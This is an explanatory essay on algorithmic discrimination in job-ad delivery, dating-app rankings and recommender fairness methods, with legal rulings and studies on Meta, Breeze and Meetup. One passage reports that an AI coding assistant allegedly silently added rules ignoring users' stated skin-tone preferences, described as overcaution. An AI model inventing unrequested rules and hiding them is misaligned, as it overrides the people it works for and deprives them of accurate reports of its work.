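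The third study, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann, compared advertisements for jobs that need the same qualifications. The researchers advertised jobs delivering pizza for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and groceries for Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart one. The pattern also appeared in software engineering and sales, as The Intercept (2021) reports. The researchers didn't find it on LinkedIn, so a large platform can deliver such advertisements without this skew.

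This design rules out several explanations. The two driving jobs need the same qualifications. If women cost more to reach, or were less interested in delivery work, that should have affected both advertisements in the same direction. The researchers could not exclude the possibility that women prefer Instacart. But a woman who is willing to deliver groceries can generally deliver pizza, and she may want to know about both jobs before choosing.

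These studies leave only a narrow defence, that some of the skew may come from accurate predictions of clicks. But Lambrecht and Tucker found a skew although women were no less interested than men, and the advertisements for driving jobs were skewed although the jobs required the same qualifications. Even an accurate prediction of clicks doesn't measure what a vacancy is worth to the person who sees it.

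Meta could settle much of the remaining dispute by showing a sample of vacancies to randomly chosen men and women and publishing how often each group clicked and applied. If women clicked half as often as men but normally got a sixth of the exposure, the auction would be adding to the difference. Meta could also check whether sex still helps predict clicks and applications once users' searches and work history are taken into account. Outsiders can't run these tests properly because they see only the audience for advertisements they have paid for.

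### The Dutch and French rulings

European law partly makes up for this lack of access by shifting the burden of proof. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and asked it to decide whether Meta had discriminated by sex and age when showing vacancies to Dutch users.

*Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026) includes an overview of the law that covers the relevant EU directive, on equal treatment of men and women at work. Under the directive, a neutral practice that disadvantages one sex is justified only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. Dutch equality law applies the same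 approach to recruitment (Law & More, *Discrimination in recruitment*).

Global Witness's figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, so it didn't have to show how Meta's software worked or why it showed the mechanic vacancy to men. Meta failed to rebut the presumption. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that data on users' gender could be part of the algorithm and didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

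On February 18, 2025, the institute ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to stop it from reinforcing stereotypes. The institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor says the experiment also showed differences between age groups.

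The label "indirect" is debatable. If the software used a woman's recorded sex to predict that she wouldn't click, and therefore showed her fewer vacancies, that looks close to direct discrimination. Lütz points out that the distinction matters for algorithms because it determines whether a company can try to justify the practice. A company accused of indirect discrimination can argue that efficient advertising is a legitimate aim and that it can't achieve this aim in a less harmful way. For direct discrimination, European employment law allows only narrow exceptions, which don't include saving money.

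Even for indirect discrimination, accuracy is only part of a justification. Meta would also have to show that its method was necessary, which is difficult if it could limit the skew with only modest drawbacks. Meta would also struggle to argue that monitoring was impractical, because it already knows most users' stated sex and gives advertisers a breakdown of their audiences. Sex, unlike race or religion, isn't on the GDPR's list of specially protected data.

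On October 10, 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, similarly found that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently because of their sex, and called this indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta's spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

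Neither ruling is binding. The Dutch institute issues opinions, and only a court could force Meta to comply, although HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* says the institute "ordered" Meta to change its system. The French deadline passed in January 2026. When Anadolu Ajansı interviewed Bannor that October, she called the Dutch ruling a precedent because an equality body had held a large technology company to a duty of care. She didn't report any change in how Meta delivers job ads.

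Meta has responded publicly since 2023 that it doesn't let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This doesn't address the complaint, since Global Witness never asked for a male or female audience. The restriction can also make the problem harder to correct, because an employer who sees that 96% of its audience is male can't buy a second campaign aimed at women. The employer can choose reach instead of clicks as its campaign objective, or advertise somewhere else, but it can't control the auction.

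Europe's AI Act may create stronger duties, because it classifies systems intended to place targeted job advertisements as high-risk. From December 2, 2027, providers of such systems will have to examine their data for bias and manage the risk of discrimination throughout the system's life. Meta may argue that its software falls outside this category because it is intended for advertising in general.

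### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the company's tools and algorithms had discriminated in showing housing advertisements. Under a settlement the same month, Meta agreed to change its delivery software by building what it calls the Variance Reduction System. It later voluntarily applied the system to job and credit advertisements.

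The system compares two audiences. The first consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's services, counted by how many advertisements they saw. The second consists of the people who actually received the advertisement, again counted by showings. For sex, the "variance" is

½ × (|men's share of the first − men's share of the second| + |women's share of the first − women's share of the second|).

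If men and women each make up half of the first audience, but women receive 60% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to remove the gap. Starting from the same even split, the Dutch mechanic vacancy would have had a variance of 46%.

While an advertisement runs, the system repeatedly measures the gap between the two audiences and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to narrow it. The part that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustments tend to narrow the gap. To measure the gap, Meta uses the sex that users state and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so its figures for race contain more error. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses the related problem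 of reducing skew when demographic data are missing.

The settlement requires 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times to have a variance of no more than 10% for sex, and 81% to meet the same limit for estimated race. An outside reviewer checks Meta's calculations, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the totals.

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real advertisements. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switched the system on, and once without the declaration. They advertised things such as a hair product, golf and university courses rather than housing, because Meta might have rejected an undeclared housing advertisement. Meta doesn't report recipients' race to advertisers, so they built audiences from North Carolina's voter records in a way that let them tell a recipient's race from their location. They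 ran 36 pairs, with a budget of $20 for each advertisement.

Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system on, it fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The researchers had to estimate the target shares by averaging the results of the advertisements with the system on, which may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. But the effect on race was also visible in the raw audiences. Black users received 60–65% of the showings of the hair-product advertisement without the system, and 43–44% when the researchers declared it as a housing advertisement.

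The correction worked much less well when the same advertisement was declared as a job or credit advertisement. Black users then received 55–60% of the showings, close to the result without any correction. This test used a single hair-product advertisement with three audiences, so it can't show how the system handles real vacancies for men and women. Still, it gives employers reason to doubt that Meta's voluntary correction for jobs is as strong as the one the settlement requires for housing.

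With the housing correction on, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of the six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Philosophers call this levelling down. If 800 men and 200 women see a vacancy and a platform achieves equality by reducing the number of men to 200, no woman is better off.

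The settlement would allow this because it measures shares instead of totals. It also counts showings instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a perfect score. Large campaigns could also escape correction, because campaigns of every size count equally towards the target. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with about 33,000 political advertisements, and found that exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of showings. They have no evidence that Meta chooses its exemptions this way, but the targets wouldn't prevent it.

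A better rule for job advertisements would require Meta to count the people reached in each group and report whether the total fell. The loss of reach may also be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that split the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system, at a lower cost.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, so the system may no longer work as it did in these tests. Employers can ask Meta whether the system still applies to vacancies and check the sex breakdown of their own campaigns.

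### The retreat from disparate impact in Washington

The Justice Department's complaint against Meta relied partly on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The doctrine doesn't require intent, so it suits cases about advertisement delivery, where a plaintiff may find a large skew without finding a manager who intended it.

The federal government turned against the disparate-impact doctrine in 2025. On April 23, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on it. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, decided to close workers' complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact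 rules for organisations that receive federal money.

This was a sharp change, particularly for job advertising. The EEOC's enforcement plan, which HRD was still quoting in early 2025, prioritized cases where employers use AI to target job advertisements in ways that "intentionally exclude or adversely impact protected groups". The words "adversely impact" describe disparate impact. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the group Real Women in Trucking had complained to the EEOC about how Facebook delivers job advertisements by age and gender. Such complaints are now much less likely to lead to federal action unless they include evidence of intent.

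The underlying law has changed less. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also applies to housing. An executive order can't overturn either, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Suing over job advertisements is also harder because federal employment law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a social network may not count as any of them.

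It is harder for an employer to argue that the law doesn't apply to it. If someone shows that an employer's recruitment methods disadvantage women, the employer must prove that the methods are related to the job and necessary for the business. A prediction of who will click on an advertisement wouldn't prove that.

Plaintiffs can also sue under state law. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. Facebook argued that it was immune under the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. A California appeals court rejected that argument in 2023 and let her claim proceed, because the claim concerned Facebook's own tools for choosing the audience.

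## Dating suggestions that follow users' racial preferences

A dating app recommends its users to one another, so its predictions affect both the person looking and the person shown. If many users prefer people of their own ethnicity, an app that correctly predicts their likes may give members of a minority fewer introductions.

### Breeze and its two questions

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) gives a detailed account of Breeze, a Dutch dating app founded in 2020 by graduates of the technical university in Delft. Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month. When two users like each other, it charges them for the match and has them set up a date straight away, without a chat. It shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so users depend more on the ranking than they would on Tinder or Happn, where they can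 keep rejecting suggestions until better ones appear.

In a survey, some Breeze users said their suggestions weren't ethnically diverse enough. The company then checked its app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. The algorithm had no access to photographs, and Breeze didn't ask users for their ethnicity, but the algorithm learned from profile texts and likes, which can indicate ethnicity. Breeze reasoned that people often prefer their own ethnicity and that most of its users were light-skinned, so the algorithm would predict lower chances of a match for dark-skinned users and rank them lower.

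Breeze took its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and asked whether it could change the algorithm to promote diversity. It also asked how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances, since this might count as favouring them because of their skin colour.

On September 6, 2023, the Institute answered that users are free to prefer a particular ethnicity when they choose a date. But Breeze provides a service, and if that service works much less well for dark-skinned users, they have less access to it. The Institute called this indirect discrimination because the algorithm didn't use ethnicity itself. Breeze therefore had to prevent the disadvantage, and the Institute said that doing so wouldn't be positive discrimination. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* quotes the ruling as saying that the change would only bring dark-skinned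 users' introductions up to the level of everyone else's.

That second answer matters because Dutch law limits positive discrimination. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women. The Institute rejected the policy as too blunt and approved it only after the university restricted it to fields where women held fewer than 35% of the posts. Weerts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that corrections to algorithms usually aren't positive discrimination, because calling a correction a privilege assumes that the data, the model and the rule for acting on its predictions were neutral beforehand.

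However, nobody had shown how far Breeze's system was from neutral, and the Institute accepted the company's suspicion without measuring the effect. It also didn't consider whether Breeze had a good enough justification, since Breeze hadn't offered one. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have succeeded if it had argued that its ranking produced more matches than random suggestions and that a less harmful method wouldn't work as well. So Breeze may never have broken the law. The case helps clarify what a company may correct, but it is poor evidence of how much the system disadvantaged dark-skinned users.

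The decision is advisory, but more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the country's senate.

### From a small gap in likes to a large gap in exposure

Suppose an app has 800 light-skinned and 200 dark-skinned members. On average, members like 20% of the profiles they see from their own group and 16% of those from the other group. A light-skinned member's profile then gets likes from 19.2% of viewers (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 16%), and a dark-skinned member's profile gets likes from 16.8% (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 20%).

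In this example, members' like rates are spread evenly up to eight points either side of their group's average. The app has no data on newcomers' tastes. If it treats all members as equally likely to like a newcomer back, ranking profiles by expected matches is the same as ranking them by popularity. If it then picks newcomers' suggestions from the 200 most popular profiles, those with like rates above about 23.5%, the pool contains 184 light-skinned members and 16 dark-skinned ones. A light-skinned member therefore has a 23% chance of being in the pool and a dark-skinned member an 8% chance, although the groups' average like rates differ by only 2.4 points. A pool of the top 100 profiles would include no dark-skinned members.

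This exaggeration is usually called popularity bias. It is plausible at Breeze because the company says, in an explanation updated on November 18, 2026, that new users mostly see profiles that are popular with other users.

Once the app learns individual tastes, it can also separate members by skin colour, even when both groups get equal exposure. Suppose it ends up showing every member five profiles a day, all from their own group. The 800 light-skinned members get 4,000 showings of light-skinned profiles and the 200 dark-skinned members get 1,000 showings of dark-skinned ones, so the average profile in each group is shown five times a day. Breeze's survey respondents may have noticed this kind of separation, which would not be visible in a count of showings.

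Breeze's system has also changed since the ruling. It now converts each user's photographs and profile text into a numerical summary and compares it with other users' summaries. Photographs can reveal skin colour, so the Institute's reason for ruling out direct discrimination in 2023 may no longer hold. Users can also join communities, some of which relate to a nationality or ethnicity. As a precaution, the system counts how many communities two users share but ignores what the communities are about. However, it also uses how often someone has liked members of a shared community, which Breeze acknowledges can still reflect ethnic preferences.

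### What counts as equal

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius examine several ways to measure the disadvantage. Demographic parity requires the average member of each group to get equal exposure. Equity requires exposure in proportion to merit, which recommendation systems often measure by popularity. In the example, dark-skinned members get 16 of the 200 places, while parity would give them 40 and equity about 36. Users' preferences therefore account for only about four of the 24 places missing under parity, and the popularity cut-off accounts for the other 20.

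The Institute said Breeze may not amplify its users' preferences. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce those preferences without amplifying them. The answer would affect four places in the example, but the ranking fails whether or not apps may do so. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also think equity is a poor fit for dating because it implies that ethnic groups differ in merit.

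Testing for parity can raise false alarms. In one hypothetical example, members of one minority usually find a partner after a single date and leave, while members of another like to date several people first. The app shows the second group more, but only because its members stay longer. Conditional demographic parity avoids this problem by comparing people who are equally active. But people whom the app rarely shows may give up on it, so their inactivity may itself result from discrimination. Under causal fairness, experts would map everything that affects exposure and decide which causes are acceptable. They might accept a member's inactivity as a cause but not other users' racism. However, experts can draw the map in different ways and get different answers.

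All these measures require the app to know which group each user belongs to. But the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers ethnicity, even if an app only infers it. Breeze could ask for explicit consent, but the users who agreed might not resemble those who refused. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias under strict conditions, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that dating apps aren't on the high-risk list. Thomas Crul, the Breeze analyst who discovered the problem, described in the conference talk *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* how the company tried to audit its system within these limits (Crul, 2024). Breeze doesn't say how exposure differs by ethnicity in its current explanation of the system.

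### Correcting the ranking without knowing anyone's ethnicity

An app can reduce popularity bias without ethnicity data. In the example, it could draw newcomers' suggestions at random from the 500 most popular profiles instead of the top 200. Dark-skinned members' share of the pool would rise from 8% to about 15%, but the average like rate would fall from 25.3% to 22.8%, so newcomers would like about a tenth fewer of their suggestions. If the app knew who was dark-skinned, it could take the most popular fifth of each group, which would achieve full parity and lower the average rate only to 25.1%. In a real app, the drop in likes will depend on how much the groups differ in popularity, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that parity can noticeably worsen a system for the average user.

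Xia and colleagues designed a dating recommendation method that gives priority to people with a low estimated chance of a match. Pizzato and Silvestrini's method makes every recommendation mutual. If an app shows each active member five profiles a day and also shows that member to those five people, every active member is shown to at least five people a day. Further research is needed to show whether either method helps dark-skinned users in practice.

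Breeze's system is partly mutual because it promises to show a member's profile to anyone that member likes. But it sends fewer profiles to members who like a large share of those they get, so a member who tries to make up for low exposure by liking more people may see fewer profiles.

Some barriers are unrelated to the ranking. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims, and it now lets couples choose where to meet. It could also advertise more to dark-skinned people, which would help if part of the problem is that too few of them use the app.

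### Whose preferences count

The main argument for following racial preferences is that nobody is entitled to a date. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law, but someone who wants to date only within her own group doesn't, and many people would resent an app that tried to change her mind. If the app makes only a few suggestions a day, each one she doesn't want also takes the place of someone she might have met.

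More exposure can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because some of the users who see them may reject or demean them over their race. *Online Dating and Mental Health among Young Sexual Minority Black Men* describes profiles that say "White men only" and users who ignore every message from men of colour. In *A conditional embrace*, a study of ethnic minorities in Swedish gay and bisexual spaces, one participant says men on Grindr sexualised his ethnicity and told him to go back to his country when he turned them down.

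However, a dating app is a business that decides who meets whom, and members of a minority can reasonably expect it to work for them too. Apryl Williams, who wrote a book on racism in online dating, told the Mozilla Foundation that many users of colour have a hunch that apps show them only to certain types of people.

The argument from intimate choice supports a woman's right to act on her own preferences, but it does not extend to an app that ranks profiles by popularity, which reflects other people's preferences. A newcomer who doesn't care about ethnicity will see few dark-skinned profiles because earlier members liked them slightly less often. Correcting the ranking does not limit her choice, and it may match her own preferences better.

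A user's own record of likes deserves more weight, though an app can still exaggerate the preference it shows. *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness* (2024) mentions a method by Paraschakis and Nilsson that fits suggestions to users' own preferences on race and religion. For example, if a user gives 70% of her likes to her own group, an app could draw 70% of her suggestions from that group, whereas a strict ranking might draw all of them from it. She would then still see people from other groups. Such a method also needs data on users' ethnicity.

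### Whether preferences follow what people see

Respect for users' racial preferences would be a weaker reason to follow them if the app helped create them. *Dating through the filters* argues that collaborative filtering can make users behave more alike and worsen racial bias. The evidence that people have racial preferences is much better than the evidence about where those preferences come from.

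In *State-level pathogen prevalence is associated with fewer interracial marriages*, Freeman, Kusano and Schug (2026) examined 16,732 American dating profiles. The odds of accepting only one's own race were 2.9 times as high for white daters as for others, and 2.6 times as high for women as for men. Daters were also more restrictive in states with more infectious disease, the link the researchers set out to test. The odds of accepting only one's own race were 45% higher in states that still banned interracial marriage when the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1967, which suggests that history matters too. These are correlations, and the researchers warn that stated preferences may differ from real ones. Someone in a nearly all-white area has little reason to list a preference, and a member of a small minority who accepted only their own group would have few people to date.

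Christian Rudder, who founded the American dating site OkCupid, has said that its match scores are the best way to predict a user's race, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). The same report says people of colour are more willing to consider white users than white users are to consider them. Because of this imbalance, an app that follows each person's tastes exactly can still give minority members less exposure. Eticas Foundation's *Racial bias on dating sites* says African Americans are ten times as likely to contact white people as white people are to contact them. But white Americans are far more numerous, so a large ratio would appear even if everyone chose at random.

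The pattern also varies by city. *Interaction Patterns of Men Who Have Sex With Men* measured the tendency of men on a dating app to start chats with men of their own race, on a scale from 0 (no tendency) to 1 (always). The results ranged from 0.023 in Birmingham, Alabama, to 0.305 in Los Angeles. An association that is accurate in one city could therefore be badly wrong in another.

The sociologist Kevin Lewis came closest to testing whether contact changes preferences. He studied heterosexual contacts among 126,134 OkCupid users over two and a half months. UC San Diego's *Race and Romance, Online* reports that most people first approached members of their own race, about as much as they do face to face. But they replied to people of other races more often than earlier research had suggested, and those who replied were then more likely to approach people of other races themselves. Global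 Dating Insights' *Racial barriers in online dating are breakable* (2013) puts the increase in interracial exchanges at 115%. The increase lasted only about a week, according to KPBS (2013).

People who reply to such messages may already be more open than those who don't, so the study can't prove that the messages changed anyone. If they did, the change was brief, which suggests that an app would have to keep its suggestions racially mixed rather than run a single campaign. Bustle's *Why Do We Choose Same-Race Partners Online?* offers another explanation, that people stick to their own race because they fear rejection. If so, an app that learned from first messages would treat that fear as a racial preference.

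An app could get better evidence by showing randomly chosen volunteers more varied suggestions for several months and checking whom they like during and after the trial. If their likes didn't change, the case for treating preferences as fixed would be stronger.

### Apps that ask for the preference

Breeze doesn't let users filter by ethnicity. They can set one "dealbreaker" of their own, and Breeze's examples include height, smoking and wanting children. According to the Eticas Foundation, Cornell researchers counted 19 dating sites that asked users for their own race or ethnicity and 11 that asked which ethnicity they preferred in a partner. South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination* reports that some apps have kept ethnicity filters but added other ways to sort people, while others have written rules against discrimination and ban people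 who send hateful messages.

A filter has the advantage of applying only the preferences of the person who sets it. It can also help members of a minority find one another, which is hard on an app where four in five profiles belong to the majority. But it removes everyone in the excluded group, however well they would otherwise match. Lewis's results suggest that some people would have replied to users they filtered out. Another participant in *A conditional embrace* objected to boxes where users select their own ethnicity and the ethnicities they like, and thought racist culture would continue as long as apps provided such boxes.

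Keeper, an American dating service, uses members' skin-tone preferences in a model of attraction. Its founder, Jake Kozloski, complained in November 2026 that Claude, the AI system his company used to write code, had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences", as Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, denied training it to sabotage work and said some such reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

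If Kozloski's account is right, Keeper's members were stating preferences that had no effect, though nobody at the company had decided to ignore them. A service can test for this by changing only the skin-tone preference on a trial account and checking whether the suggestions change.

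## Limiting an association and what it costs in accuracy

A company can limit an accurate association by deleting the attribute behind it, restricting where the system uses it, or changing the recommendations directly. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts such fixes by whether engineers apply them to the data before training, to the model during training, or to the finished recommendations. Lighter fixes are usually easier to reverse, but they leave more of the association in place. Engineers should generally start with the lightest fix and move to a heavier one only when measurements show that the lighter one has failed.

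### Deleting the attribute

The lightest measure is to remove the column marked "sex" and retrain the system, though proxies may still carry the same information.

Spotify tested this on a model that recommends podcasts. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the model with and without users' gender as an input. The model represents each user by a vector, and the researchers trained a classifier to guess users' gender from those vectors. The classifier was right 99% of the time when the model was trained with gender and about 82% of the time when it was trained without it, compared with 50% for random guessing.

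On the researchers' main measure, the deletion weakened the link between sports podcasts and men by 22% and the link between true-crime podcasts and women by 19%. The researchers examined the vectors rather than the podcasts users received, so the study doesn't show how much the recommendations changed.

*LEGO* (2025), which proposes a method for removing several attributes at once, points out that user vectors can encode gender, race and age even though none of them appears in the training data. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because the data has no entries for these attributes that could be deleted first.

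An engineer can test whether deletion has failed by training a classifier to recover the attribute, as Beattie and colleagues did. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) uses two kinds of classifier as attackers, which is sensible because one may miss a pattern that the other finds. But a successful attack doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. If men and women differ in their taste for podcasts, any good description of taste will help predict sex. The engineer should also check the recommendation that caused the concern, for example by counting how often women who have searched for programming see technology groups.

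Deleting the association reduces accuracy most for new users, because the site has little other information about them. To estimate the loss, suppose the earlier hypothetical site, with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, can show a technology group to only 10,000 newcomers.

| Rule | Men who join | Women who join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it only to men | 622 | 0 | 622 |
| Ignore sex | 311 | 137 | 448 |

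Ignoring sex loses the site 174 joins, or 28% of the total. But a manager who looks only at total joins will overlook the 137 women. The first rule never shows the group to women, so the site also collects no evidence about which new women would have liked it.

For every woman who joins under the second rule, about 2.3 fewer men join. If the site values every join equally, the rule that excludes women is better. The two rules are equally good if joining is worth 2.3 times as much to a woman as to a man, perhaps because she has fewer other ways into the field. The site could also make room to show the group to all 20,000 newcomers. Then 896 of them would join, and nobody would lose a place on the list.

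This cost should fade as the newcomers use the site, because their searches screen off their sex.

### Meetup's "horrible feature"

Deleting all data on users' sex also prevents its use where nobody objects to it. Some groups on Meetup are only for women, and a system without this data will keep suggesting them to men. Meetup therefore kept the attribute and limited what its system could combine it with.

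Meetup's *When Recommendation Systems Go Bad* (2015) announced a talk by Evan Estola, a senior engineer who worked on the site's recommendations. In machine learning, a feature is a fact that a model can weigh, and some features combine two facts. Estola accepted combining "this group is only for women" with "this user is a man" to steer men away from women-only groups. He said a model must never treat the combination of "this group is about technology" and "this user is a woman" as a reason not to suggest the group, and he called this a "horrible feature".

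Among the newcomers in the example, being a woman multiplies the odds of joining a technology group by about 0.42. A model that could use the horrible feature would learn this and make slightly better predictions. Meetup's rule therefore reduces accuracy slightly, and somebody has to decide to accept that. Estola made the same point in an interview with MLconf, a machine-learning conference, when he asked how an algorithm could know that using a feature is unethical "without a human saying so".

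Meetup could enforce the rule because it used logistic regression, a simple kind of model that uses only the combinations of features engineers write for it, so they can leave one out. The model assigns each feature a weight and adds up the weights that apply to a user and a group. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the user will join, so a weight of *w* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *w*.

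Estola published some of the weights, including one of −3.0459 for a feature called GenderUnmatchFeature. The name doesn't settle what the feature encodes, but under Estola's rule it should equal 1 when a group is restricted to one sex and the user is of the other, and 0 otherwise. If so, a mismatch multiplies the odds of joining by about 0.05. A man who would otherwise have a 10% chance of joining a women-only group gets a predicted chance of about 0.5%, which is harmless and probably right.

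The same number would be alarming if the feature equalled 1 whenever most of a group's members were of the other sex. The model would then predict a 2% chance for a woman who had searched for programming and had a 30% chance of joining a mostly male Python group. The list of weights would look the same under either definition, so a reviewer should read the code that sets the feature and try it on a few cases like these.

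Estola's method can also fail through features that don't seem to be about sex. For example, an engineer might add a score for how closely a user resembles a group's existing members. If most members of the Python group are men, the score will be lower for many women. Women would then be shown the group less often, on average, than men with the same search history, even though the model contains no forbidden feature. A safer default is to keep sex out of every feature unless someone has approved that particular use and recorded the reason.

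### Keeping sex and interests in separate models

Many modern systems build their own combinations of facts, so engineers can't prevent a combination simply by not writing it. X's main feed, for example, uses no hand-engineered features. *When Recommendations Systems Go Bad* (Estola, 2016) proposes giving different data to different models and combining their predictions, a method it calls "data segregation via ensemble modelling".

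An events site could train one model on users' interests, searches and location, without their sex. A second, much smaller model would receive the user's sex and whether a group is restricted to men or women, but not the group's subject. The site would use the second model's result to adjust the odds from the first. For a woman who has searched for programming, the first model might predict a 30% chance of joining a Python group. The second model would not change that figure if the group is open to everyone. Neither model receives both the user's sex and the group's subject, so neither can learn directly that women join technology groups less often.

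This separation prevents the site from using some combinations it might have wanted. For example, a film site built this way couldn't use the fact that new female users watch more of the romances it suggests. Engineers also have to maintain two models, although the second can be as simple as a list of rules.

An engineer can easily undo the separation by accident. A flexible third model trained on both predictions and users' sex can relearn the association, so the site should combine the predictions by a fixed formula. An engineer may also unknowingly reintroduce information about sex by adding vectors from another team's model to the interest model. Beattie and colleagues warn that companies often reuse vectors from one recommendation model as inputs to others, and the Spotify vectors still carried information about gender after the deletion.

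Even if everyone follows the rules, the interest model can use proxies for sex, such as yoga membership. Training a classifier to predict sex from the model's inputs will show how much information about sex they contain. Comparing exposure between men and women with similar searches will show whether this information affects what they see.

### Training against the association

If proxies keep restoring an association, engineers can train the system to stop using it. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020) does this for recommendations of occupations and college majors. Its method is meant to keep what people's hobbies and tastes reveal about suitable careers but remove what they reveal about sex. For instance, liking the Barbie doll page on Facebook may predict that someone is a woman, and the model therefore rates her as less likely to study computer science.

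They first trained a neural network on a large amount of uncontroversial data, such as the Facebook pages people had liked, which gave each user a vector. They then averaged the women's vectors, averaged the men's, and took the difference as the direction in which the two sexes differ. Finally, they subtracted from every user's vector the part that lay along that direction. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers and the sexes differed only in the first, a user's vector of (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8).

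A second problem remained after the vectors were altered, because fewer women than men in the data had chosen computer science. The researchers therefore trained the network on majors with a penalty for giving men and women different average chances of the same major. They set the target difference at zero. They could have set it at the difference already in the data, which would have penalised the network only for exaggerating that difference. Choosing this technical setting means deciding whether a system may reproduce an inequality.

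The loss of accuracy was small. The hit rate in the table is the share of test users whose actual occupation ranked in the top five of 17, or whose actual major ranked in the top ten when compared with 100 other majors chosen at random. The gap is a typical difference between the chances predicted for men and women, converted from the researchers' measure.

| Task | Training | Hit rate | Gap between the sexes |
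|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Ordinary | 66.7% | About 21% |
| Occupations | With both corrections | 67.0% | About 9% |
| College majors | Ordinary | 55.9% | About 46% |
| College majors | With both corrections | 55.1% | About 35% |

Islam and colleagues also illustrate the change with computer science. Women were 27% of the Facebook users in the data who had chosen that major, and 48% of the users for whom the corrected system ranked it first. Women made up 62% of everyone in the data, so if the test users had a similar mix, a man was still about 1.8 times as likely as a woman to get computer science as his top recommendation. In the users' actual choices, men were 4.5 times as likely to have picked it.

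These results do not prove that fairness has almost no downside. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by a rule that allowed accuracy to fall by up to 2%, so the small loss is partly a product of the design. They also measured accuracy by how well a system predicts the job or major a person already has. If some women had avoided computer science because people discouraged them, a system that recommended it to them would score worse even if the recommendation was good. The actual loss to users could therefore be smaller than the measured one, but only a live test could show that.

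The cruder approach of discarding users until the data contained equal numbers of men and women did much worse. It cut the hit rate for majors from 40% to 32% in a similar network without the extra training on Facebook likes. That training raised accuracy and also reduced the gap, so a company with a poor model may get both benefits by improving it before adding any penalty.

Newer methods often use an adversary, a second network trained to predict each user's sex from the user's vector. Engineers train the recommendation system to predict clicks well while making the adversary fail. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that learns several versions of each user's vector, from lightly to heavily corrected. A company can choose a level of correction after training instead of training a new system for each level. The method also penalises any version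 that makes a user's sex easier to predict than the version before it. Chen and colleagues report that it balanced accuracy and fairness at least as well as earlier methods.

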